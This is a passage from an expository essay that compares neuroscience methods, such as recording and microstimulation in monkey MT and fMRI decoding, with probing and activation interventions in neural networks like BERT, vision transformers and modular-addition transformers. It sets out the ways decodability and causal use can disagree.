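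They therefore recorded from 60 MT neurons while two monkeys did the task. To compare a neuron with a monkey, they imagined an observer who sees only the firing of that neuron and of an "antineuron", which is identical but prefers the opposite direction. The observer chooses the direction preferred by whichever of the two fires more:

P(correct) = P(r_pref > r_null)

Here r_pref is the neuron's response on a random trial with motion in its preferred direction, and r_null is its response on a random trial with motion in the opposite direction. Comparing the two responses is a very simple probe. For one neuron, the imagined observer's threshold was 4.4% of the dots, compared with 6.1% for the monkey on the same trials. The difference was not statistically significant. For 76% of the neurons, the two thresholds were within a factor of two.

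*The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) extended the comparison to 216 neurons and again found that most were about as sensitive as the animal. Earlier studies of other visual abilities had usually found that only the most sensitive neurons came close, but most of those studies had measured neurons and behaviour at different times and under different conditions, and often in different species.

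### Why the researchers also had to change the signal

The recordings showed that MT carries enough information for the task, but another area could carry the same information and determine the monkey's choice. MT's directional signals would then be like the copied units in the equality network, which have no effect on the output even though a probe can decode them perfectly.

The toxin experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that MT supplied a general drive and the monkey didn't use its directional signals. In that case, damage to MT would still impair the monkey's judgement, and recordings would still reveal the direction of motion. A better test is to change the directional signal and predict which way the monkey's judgement will shift.

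Salzman, Britten and Newsome did this with a weak electric current. Earlier work suggested that the current would directly activate neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip, roughly the size of a column. They applied the current on half of the trials, chosen at random, for as long as the dots were visible. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, explains that combining a current with a visual stimulus should produce a more natural pattern of activity than a current alone.

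If the monkey uses the neurons at the electrode, the current should make it report their preferred direction more often. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted the monkey's choices towards the preferred direction. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and in another the figure was 20.1%.

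Newsome and colleagues also considered whether the current was pushing the eyes towards one of the lights. This is unlikely, because the neurons' preferred directions and the positions of the lights varied widely between experiments. In one case, two sites only 250 micrometres apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite ways. When the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons don't respond to, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared.

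The logic is close to that of an interchange intervention, because the researchers predicted the change in behaviour from what the neurons encode. The test is less precise, however, because they could predict a bias but not the answer on each trial, and they didn't know exactly which neurons the current had activated. They concluded that the monkeys' judgements in this task depend partly on MT, though they had chosen the display to suit MT neurons. *Dissociation of Neuronal and Psychophysical Responses to Local and Global Motion* (Hedges, Gartshteyn and colleagues, 2011) reports a case in which perception and MT activity did not match.

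The result also applies only to direction. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* notes that most MT neurons also respond selectively to the small differences between the two eyes' images that indicate depth. Someone could decode depth from the same neurons, but would need a separate experiment to find out whether the monkey uses it. Newsome and colleagues showed by stimulation that the monkey uses MT's direction signals, but they did not find the circuit that turns those signals into a decision, and left that question for future research.

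### The argument over linear decoding

Researchers can rarely stimulate single columns in a healthy human brain. Many instead use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They train a linear classifier to tell from the pattern across voxels what a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine an inference that often follows. The decoder's dictum, as they call it, says that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They define a representation as a state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. This definition is close to the first two of Harding's conditions.

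A serious argument supports the dictum. The signals leaving the eye already contain all the visual information that the brain can act on, so later areas must be putting it into a more usable form. In a simple model, a neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, which is also what a linear classifier computes. If a linear classifier can distinguish faces from houses, then a single downstream neuron with suitable connections could too. Some neuroscientists therefore define information as explicitly represented when a linear combination of neurons' activity can recover it. They reject more flexible classifiers for this purpose because those might extract information that the brain could not.

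Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain could use it. In one fMRI study, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and with 65% accuracy from the region that includes the human counterpart of MT. Most neurons in the MT region encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, so accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that V1 is the area specialised for motion. Later work suggested that the classifier benefited from a bias in how early visual areas respond to different directions, which has little to do with how their neurons encode motion.

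Decoding can also miss information that is there. Single-neuron recordings show that certain face-processing areas in monkeys strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but a classifier could not recover this from fMRI data.

One improvement is to check whether decoding goes along with behaviour. In a 2007 study, people judged the shapes of objects during a scan. Researchers could decode shape from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, but decoding failed on incorrect answers only in the later area. Like the weaker encoding of number when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, this suggests that the decoded information is used. Ritchie and colleagues accept it as evidence of use but don't think it is sufficient, because information that the brain ignores can be correlated with information that it uses.

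Ritchie and colleagues recommend using a psychological model to test whether the arrangement of activity patterns predicts behaviour. For example, if people decide by comparing an object with a boundary between two categories, they should respond faster to objects whose activity patterns lie further from the boundary. Two studies found this relationship. Ritchie and colleagues say that such results show how research should proceed but don't settle what the brain represents. De Brigard's *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* also rejects the inference from decoding to representation.

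The argument for the dictum supports a weaker conclusion, that decodable information is available to later neurons. Even this is doubtful for fMRI, because neurons receive signals from other neurons, not from voxels. It is much more plausible for a transformer, where a probe can read the same vector that the next layer reads. An MLP neuron in that layer begins by computing a weighted sum of the vector, so it could pick out much the same information in one step. Whether any neuron does so depends on the weights that training produced, so the main problem with applying the dictum to transformers is that decodable information may not be used.

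### Sound localisation and the Jeffress model

Research on how animals locate sounds went in the opposite order, from behaviour to neurons. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1907 the physicist Lord Rayleigh reported an experiment in which each ear heard a low tone of a slightly different frequency, so the timing difference between the ears kept changing. Listeners heard the sound move from side to side, which showed that they could use timing to locate sounds, at least for low tones.

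A simple model treats the head as a sphere of radius r. If c is the speed of sound and θ is the angle of a distant source from straight ahead, in radians, the difference in arrival time is:

Δt = (r / c)(θ + sin θ)

For a head with a radius of 8.75 centimetres, a sound directly to one side reaches the nearer ear about 656 microseconds before the other. For a sound one degree from straight ahead, the difference is about 9 microseconds. People can detect differences of around 10 microseconds, although a single nerve impulse lasts roughly a hundred times as long. Researchers knew what problem the neurons responsible had to solve, and how precisely, before anyone looked for them.

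In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a solution. Suppose that a row of neurons receives signals from both ears, and that each neuron responds most when the two signals arrive together. The nerve fibres from the ears have different lengths, so they delay the signals by different amounts. If d_L and d_R are the delays from the left and right ears to a given neuron, and t_L and t_R are the times at which the sound reaches each ear, the neuron responds most when:

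t_L + d_L = t_R + d_R

If a sound reaches the left ear 300 microseconds before the right, the most active neuron will be the one whose signal from the left ear takes 300 microseconds longer to arrive than its signal from the right. That neuron's position in the row therefore represents the direction of the sound. Jeffress's algorithm also produces its representation, because comparing the delays creates the map.

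Anatomists therefore knew what to look for, and in the 1980s Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found it in barn owls. Fibres from the two ears enter a part of the owl's brainstem from opposite sides, and the delay changes steadily along them, much as Jeffress had imagined.

The evidence for the proposal is weaker in mammals. David McAlpine and colleagues reported in 2001 that many neurons in guinea pigs respond best to time differences longer than the animal's head can produce. Those neurons would make little sense as points on a map of directions. Antje Brand and colleagues found in 2002 that blocking inhibitory signals in gerbils moved neurons' preferred time differences towards zero, which suggests that the delay depends on precisely timed inhibition as well as the length of the fibres. One alternative is that mammals compare the overall activity of two broadly tuned groups of neurons,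 one on each side of the brain. Researchers still disagree about how much of Jeffress's model applies to mammals.

Decoding alone would not easily have distinguished these possibilities, because a classifier could recover the direction of a sound from either a map or two broad groups of neurons. But the hypotheses predict different effects of stimulation. If the brain reads a map, activating a few neurons should pull the perceived direction towards their place on it. If it compares two groups, activating any neurons in one group should push the perceived direction further to one side. The owl algorithm was therefore useful for studying mammals even where it failed, because it gave researchers specific predictions to reject.

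### Known algorithms that standard methods miss

Nobody can check an analysis of a brain against a known correct answer, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers and games consoles. They used an accurate simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

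They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others, and some were necessary for only one. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, which different games use at different times, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game.

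Recording was just as misleading. Neuroscientists often plot how a neuron's firing varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, plotting how often each switched on against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors showed strong relationships, but the five they present have no direct role in determining brightness. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game for other reasons.

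They also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six underlying signals. One of these closely followed the signal for whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. The processor uses that information, but finding it revealed little about how the chip works. Showing that a system uses decoded information can therefore leave most of its algorithm unexplained.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge limits to the comparison. Brains differ from processors, and they simulated only the start of each game, which involves many operations at once. They think removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They also note that someone with a strong understanding of binary encoding might be able to search for an adder. This fits Marr's account of why representation and algorithm belong together, since an adder is hard to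 recognise without knowing what its inputs stand for.

The study is strong evidence that complete data alone don't explain a system. It is weaker evidence against interventions in general, because Jonas and Kording removed transistors but didn't test a hypothesis by replacing one stored number with another and predicting the result. Such a test could have confirmed that a group of transistors adds, but only if someone had first hypothesized that it did.

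### Why circuits need an account of behaviour

Neuroscientists have increasingly powerful tools for switching circuits on and off, which can test whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that it is equally important to break the behaviour itself into its component parts, through theory and careful experiments.

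Finding that a component is necessary for Donkey Kong is only as informative as our description of the game. If we don't know that the game requires addition, we can't recognise a component that adds. In sound localisation, by contrast, researchers already knew that listeners compare arrival times, so they could ask what a neuron contributes to that comparison.

He and colleagues give Marr's analogy that someone who wants to understand how birds fly should start with aerodynamics, not the material of feathers. They also cite Krakauer and colleagues on the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all of its neurons and their connections, but the map was not enough to explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

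An account of behaviour can also change which parts researchers look at. Vilas and colleagues write that scientists had long supposed that recognising speech involves dividing a continuous stream of sound into segments. To find out how the brain does this, they productively studied rhythms in the activity of large groups of neurons rather than the detailed wiring of circuits. A wiring diagram alone would not have suggested that choice. Jonas and Kording saw similar rhythms in the microprocessor, where they were just by-products of its computation, so the rhythms were useful in speech research largely because of the theory that guided it.

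This argument doesn't require every study to start with behaviour. Researchers in the MT experiments knew where to put the electrode and what effect to expect only because earlier studies had discovered what single neurons respond to and how they are arranged.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Geiger and colleagues begin their paper on computational explanation by imagining that scientists could record and change any activity in a brain with unlimited precision. For artificial networks this is nearly true already, since the main limit is the cost of computation. It removes several problems that Newsome and colleagues faced:

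- **Which units change.** A current activates an uncertain set of neurons around an electrode. Activation patching changes exactly the activations that the researcher selects.
- **What they change to.** A current forces neurons to fire in an artificial pattern, whereas patching can insert values that the network produced on another input.
- **What else varies.** A monkey never sees the same trial in exactly the same state twice, so its choices must be averaged over many trials. A network can process the same input again with only one activation changed.
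- **Recovery.** After a small injury to MT, a monkey returned to its earlier performance within a week of daily practice. A network with fixed weights can't relearn between tests, although other components may compensate immediately during the same run.

Better access doesn't remove the difference between decoding and use, which researchers have since found in networks too, and it doesn't supply the hypothesis to test. Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their microprocessor, but their analyses still didn't explain how it processed information.

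Neighbouring MT neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to similar directions of motion, so experimenters could use an electrode to strengthen the signal for one direction without having to work out how the brain combines its neurons, whereas researchers studying a network must usually find the right direction in activation space first. If they find that direction by training it to produce the desired change in behaviour, as in distributed alignment search, success on the training examples is partly built in. Newsome and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the neurons' preferred direction first and then predicting what stimulation would do. The closest equivalent in a network is to fit a probe without interventions, then test whether moving activations along the probe's direction changes the output as predicted.

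Networks also lack some of the clues that biology gives about which problem is being solved. The width of an animal's head, for example, determines which time differences its brain must detect. A language model's training objective, predicting the next token, is known exactly, but it doesn't specify which smaller problems the model has learned to solve along the way. He and colleagues use deception as an example. Before looking for a circuit that produces lies, researchers need to define what counts as a lie for a language model and what counts as telling one successfully. They think interpretability researchers have paid much less attention to these questions than to finding the parts responsible.

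## Experiments on networks where decoding and causal effect disagree

The copied units in the equality network show that a network could hold information it never uses, but someone put those units there by hand. Trained networks contain similar cases, as well as the opposite case, where changing an activation changes the answer although a probe can barely recover the relevant property from that activation. Both kinds of mismatch have several possible causes, and only some are reasons to trust one method over the other.

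### Deleting linguistic properties from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network relies on a property by deleting it from the activations, using an existing procedure that removes one probe direction after another. They applied the procedure to BERT's last layer for six linguistic properties and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any deletion. They also removed the same number of random directions as a control, because any large change to the activations might lower accuracy.

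| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
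| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting the word. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion lowered BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. When they hid the word and BERT had to infer it from context, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

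The top row of the table is harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions now harmed performance more than removing the targeted ones. They then tried two newer methods that remove about one direction per class, which meant 41 directions for grammatical relations instead of 779. Accuracy still fell from 94%, but only to 79% with one method and 87% with the other, while removing 41 random directions made almost no difference. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but most of the original drop came from removing other information along with them.

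Elazar and colleagues also deleted properties from earlier layers. For part of speech, the layer with the best probe score was a poor guide to where deletion hurt performance most. When the input included the word, linear probes recovered its part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but deletion hurt performance most at layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, deletion hurt performance most around layer 3, although probes recovered part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

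### Where BERT uses grammatical number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Karim Lasri and colleagues chose a property, grammatical number, that their task requires. BERT had to rank "goes" above "go" for the hidden verb in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". They removed information about number from one layer at a time, either at the subject noun or at the position of the hidden verb. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on the task fell.

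| Layer | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number deleted at the noun | 32 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number deleted at the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 |

Removing random directions from any of these layers lowered performance by at most one point. The pattern fits a network that transfers grammatical number from the noun to the verb and finishes around layer 8. Probe scores alone would not have shown when this happens. A linear probe could recover number from the noun at every layer, including the last four, where deleting it no longer mattered. At the hidden verb, a probe could recover number almost completely by layer 7, two layers before deleting it there began to lower performance.

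Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the researchers cut the verb's attention to the noun over a range of layers, and by up to 40 when they cut every word's attention to the noun. Much of the information about grammatical number evidently travels through other words, so later layers can restore it after the researchers delete it at the verb.

The experiment also showed that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Deleting the directions that a probe had learned from verbs did no harm at the noun, and deleting those learned from nouns did no harm at the hidden verb. A single probe trained on both could recover number from either almost perfectly, but deleting its directions had little effect at the verb. An accurate probe can therefore rely on a direction that the network does not use at that position.

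This is good evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of number, but it has two limits. First, the researchers removed 13 to 70 directions between layers 1 and 12, although number has only two values. Second, deletion shows that BERT needs something in those directions, but it doesn't show that replacing a singular with a plural would change "goes" to "go". An interchange intervention would test that.

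### A vision transformer that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in one network. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images containing one to ten objects, and it learned to do this perfectly. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. It also has a summary token, separate from the patches, that collects information from them and that the network uses to produce its answer.

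For their main experiment, they took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a second image without B. They then copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time:

1. Copying object B into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty patches in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. This worked only in early layers.
2. Copying object A between the runs also made the answer follow the image it came from, but only in middle layers. This is surprising because A was present in both images.
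3. Copying the summary token had this effect only in the final layers.

They also trained linear probes to recover the total count from a single token. All the probes did poorly in early layers. The table compares the two methods in later layers.

| Token and layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Weak but rising | Changes the answer |
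| Object, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| Summary, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| Summary, final layers | High | Changes the answer |

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still transferring information from the object tokens to the summary token in the middle layers, but that by the final layers the summary token holds an answer and the object tokens no longer influence it. They call this account preliminary, but it closely resembles the transfer of number in BERT. In both networks, causal influence moves from the source to the destination over the layers, and a probe can still recover the information from the source after the source has lost its influence.

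Patching replaces all 768 numbers in a token's activation, whereas the probe tests only whether the total count can be read from them linearly. Suppose that three tokens hold the values 1, 2 and 1, and a later layer adds them to get 4. Changing any one of these values would change the total, even though a probe could not decode the total from a single token. If each token carries part of the answer in this way, we'd expect a weak probe score and a strong patching effect.

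Some of Huang and Chang's further tests fit this explanation. They copied a rectangle's activations from an image with three objects into an image that contained only the rectangle. In two middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, but it never produced 3. When the source image had four objects, copying the rectangle alone gave 2, copying the rectangle and one square gave 3 in some layers, and copying the rectangle and any two squares never gave 4. If each token carried the full count, we might expect the answer to change directly to the source's total. But the tokens that weren't replaced still came from a one-object image, so mixing conflicting totals could also produce an answer in between.

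The summary token shows the opposite pattern. The count can be decoded from its activation in the middle layers, but replacing that activation has no effect. Each later layer adds to this token, so new information from the object tokens may outweigh the patched value. One could test this by patching the summary token and then blocking its attention to the rest of the image. If the answer followed the patched value, the network would be able to use the count in the middle layers but would normally update it.

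The result for the final object tokens is less puzzling. After the last attention layer has copied information from them, nothing in those tokens can affect the answer, even if a probe can decode it accurately.

Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern, but they studied only one trained network. They also had only 750 training images, fewer than the 768 numbers each probe takes as input, so the weak scores may be partly due to a shortage of data. That can't be the whole explanation, because probes on the summary token scored above 90% in the same layers.

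### Removing single directions from a puzzle solver

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, a high-level one that changes slowly and a low-level one that changes more often. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied it on Sudoku and mazes over 16 steps and trained probes on its activations for a third kind of puzzle.

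By the last step of a Sudoku, a linear probe on the high-level state detected with 88% accuracy whether a digit was repeated in its row. But removing the probe's direction had almost no effect on the solution, no more than removing a random direction. Setting the whole high-level state to zero at the last step lowered the share of correct cells by 26 percentage points.

In mazes, linear probes predicted whether the network's path was valid about equally well from either state, with 96% accuracy from the high-level state and 92% from the low-level one. But the two states differed greatly in their causal effect. From step 4 onwards, patching in the low-level state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while patching in the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

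Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probe directions have no causal relevance. This conclusion is reasonable for each direction taken alone, but their result is weaker evidence about the properties that the probes decode. Each state has 512 dimensions, and removing one direction does not delete information that also lies along others. Elazar and colleagues kept removing directions for this reason.

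Rodrigues and Kang also retrained the probes with different random seeds. For some maze properties, such as whether a cell was a dead end, the probes had similar accuracy but almost unrelated directions. Either many directions carry these properties, or the probes learned little beyond which label is most common. In either case, we wouldn't expect removing one probe's direction to have much effect.

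They also used sparse autoencoders to look for a small set of important features. Deleting the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by about 3.6 points, but deleting 50 random ones lowered it by about 3.4. This may mean that the network spreads its computation widely, as they suggest, or that the most active features are not the most important ones.

### The final answer and the answer about to be written

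Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a probe might predict the final answer from activations partway through this reasoning even if the model has not yet decided. A model that considers several candidate answers names them along the way, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. The probe could therefore be recovering the next candidate the model will mention.

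To separate these possibilities, they used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. They included only cases where the model had not yet named the right answer but later got it right. From the same activations, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer. After subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, the gap between the probes was:

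(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

The next candidate was almost perfectly decodable, but the final answer was barely decodable until the model was about to write it. Accuracy for the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion to 86% one token before. The researchers also added an artificial answer signal to the activations, and the probe detected it even at a tenth of its full strength. The probe would therefore probably have detected a strong signal of the same kind, but the model could encode its answer in some other way.

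The result did not hold in every setting. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, probe accuracy was 63 points above baseline for the final answer, but only 23 points above its baseline for the next option mentioned. The final answer was decodable even before the model had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues could not determine why the result differed, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe had all changed. They tried to vary the model and task separately, but some probes did not train properly. They rightly treat this as a failure of the probes rather than evidence that the information was missing.

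They also attempted a causal test by moving activations in the direction that should have made the probe favour a different candidate. As a check, they first tried this at the point where the model writes its final answer, where a working method should have an effect. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment. Without that check, someone could have reported the failure as evidence that the model does not use the information the probe decodes.

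In a later exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the model's entire layer-20 state at the token before a candidate's name with the state from before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. This suggests that the next mention and the final answer are at least partly separate, but they note that the effect on the next name is close to expected, since the full state before a word must contain the information that later layers use to produce it.

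### Reasons for a disagreement

Leftover information gives the strongest support to the view that the methods compete. If changing the count in a final-layer object token does not affect the model's answer, a probe that finds the count there cannot help explain that answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the same problem within single probes. It used sparse autoencoders to separate features that only the probe relied on from features that also affected the model's output. Removing probe-only features mostly changed the probe's predictions, while removing the same number of shared features changed the model's output much more often.

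Even so, a causal test at one token in one layer can mislead. Someone who removed grammatical number only from the noun's representation in BERT's layer 10 would conclude that the model does not use the subject's number, although it uses that information a few layers earlier.

Sometimes decoding and causal effect disagree because the network has not yet read the information, or will update it before using it. This may explain the result for the summary token in the counting network's middle layers. The two results are compatible because a probe tests when information is available, while an intervention tests when changing it makes a difference. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on a single direction in the model Chameleon-7B remained informative from layer 0 to layer 15, which narrowed the search but did not identify layer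 5 as the layer where intervening on that direction had its largest effect.

An intervention can miss information that a network uses if the network stores that information in more than one place. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that a probe may learn to use one copy while the network uses another. An intervention based on the probe would then leave the output unchanged.

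The researchers found that BERT stores syntactic information redundantly. Either half of a word's activation provided nearly as much information about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure as the whole did. They therefore trained probes while randomly hiding parts of the activation, which forced the probes to use every copy. Interventions based on these probes changed BERT's predictions in some cases where ordinary probes had suggested little or no effect. In those cases, a better probe corrected a false negative from a causal test. The result doesn't show which copy BERT uses, because the interventions change all of them.

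A network may also encode a property nonlinearly, or encode something other than the property a researcher chose. In the maze experiments, more flexible probes improved accuracy on the low-level state by up to 17 points for some properties, so linear probes had missed some of the information. For Sudoku, the average gain was below one point, so nonlinearity is unlikely to explain why removing directions had a weak effect. When patching has a strong effect but a probe does poorly, the network may still represent something relevant, which is a reason to try another kind of probe or another variable.

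Damage from an intervention makes information the network doesn't use look important. Random controls can reveal this damage, as they did when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment, and so can probes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) checks interventions with a separate probe, never trained on altered activations, and defines removal as complete when that probe assigns equal probability to every value of the property.

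Decoding and causal effect can also disagree because of how a probe learns its direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used one procedure to decode relations between concepts in four models, but intervening on the resulting directions often had little effect in Qwen3 14B. Such a result could mean that the model does not use the information, or that the procedure found the wrong direction.

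Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how the second problem can arise. They studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the weight a probe gives to each one is:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, while a second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction, even though it barely varies. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001, and the probe points almost entirely along the first.

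Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. For each probe, they swapped the part of the activation along the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction gave an average squared error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. The best penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by distributed alignment search, which trains on interventions directly.

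Testing a probe on new examples does not always expose the problem. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unpenalised probe predicted new examples about ten times more accurately than the best penalised one, but interventions along its directions had almost no effect.

The researchers chose the penalty by its effect in interventions, so some agreement with distributed alignment search is unsurprising. But they chose from only about a dozen probes, each trained solely to decode. In Llama, the chosen probe's direction was 26 degrees from the one found by distributed alignment search, compared with 85 degrees for the unpenalised probe. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the decoding data must have contained information about which direction the model uses.

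## Whether the evidence singles out one algorithm

More than one algorithm may fit the evidence, even when researchers know what a network represents and have shown that it uses that information. The clearest example comes from small networks that learn modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock.

### Numbers on a circle

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1. With a modulus p in place of 12, the task is to find c = a + b (mod p). Networks that learn it usually represent each number n as a point on a circle:

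E_n = (cos wn, sin wn), where w = 2πk/p

On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each number sits w = 30 degrees past the one before. If k is 5, each step covers 150 degrees, and the numbers fall on the same twelve points in a different order. The number k is a frequency, and describing numbers by waves of a few chosen frequencies gives a Fourier representation.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also began to answer nearly all the others correctly. Its embeddings placed the numbers on circles of six frequencies, but its later parts made significant use of only five. A probe on the embeddings could therefore have found a sixth circle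 that contributes little to the answer.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds angles. For each frequency, it does the following:

1. Look up cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb in the embeddings.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. Give every possible answer c the score cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc, which equals cos w(a+b−c).

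The network then adds up the scores from all its frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same position as 30 degrees, where the 1 is. The score for 1 is cos 0° = 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 each score cos 30° = 0.87, so the margin is small. Adding a second circle with k = 5 widens the margin. On that circle the neighbours are 150 degrees away and score −0.87, so their totals are 0, while the total for 1 is 2.

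The evidence for this account is strong. The predicted cosines and sines explained more than 90% of the variation along each direction of MLP activity that the output layer reads. The formula for the final scores explained 95% of their variation. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer can do this through attention, which multiplies attention weights by the information a head copies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only average its inputs. This network also learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

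It works with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, and the midpoint of 11 and 2 is at the same angle but further from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195 degrees, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. Doubling either angle gives the position of 1, which is the right answer for all three pairs. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices, so the network only has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint. It can do this without multiplying its inputs by using absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU units.

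The two algorithms give these scores to an answer c:

Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The extra factor in the pizza formula depends on how far apart a and b are. For a single circle with k = 1, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
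| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

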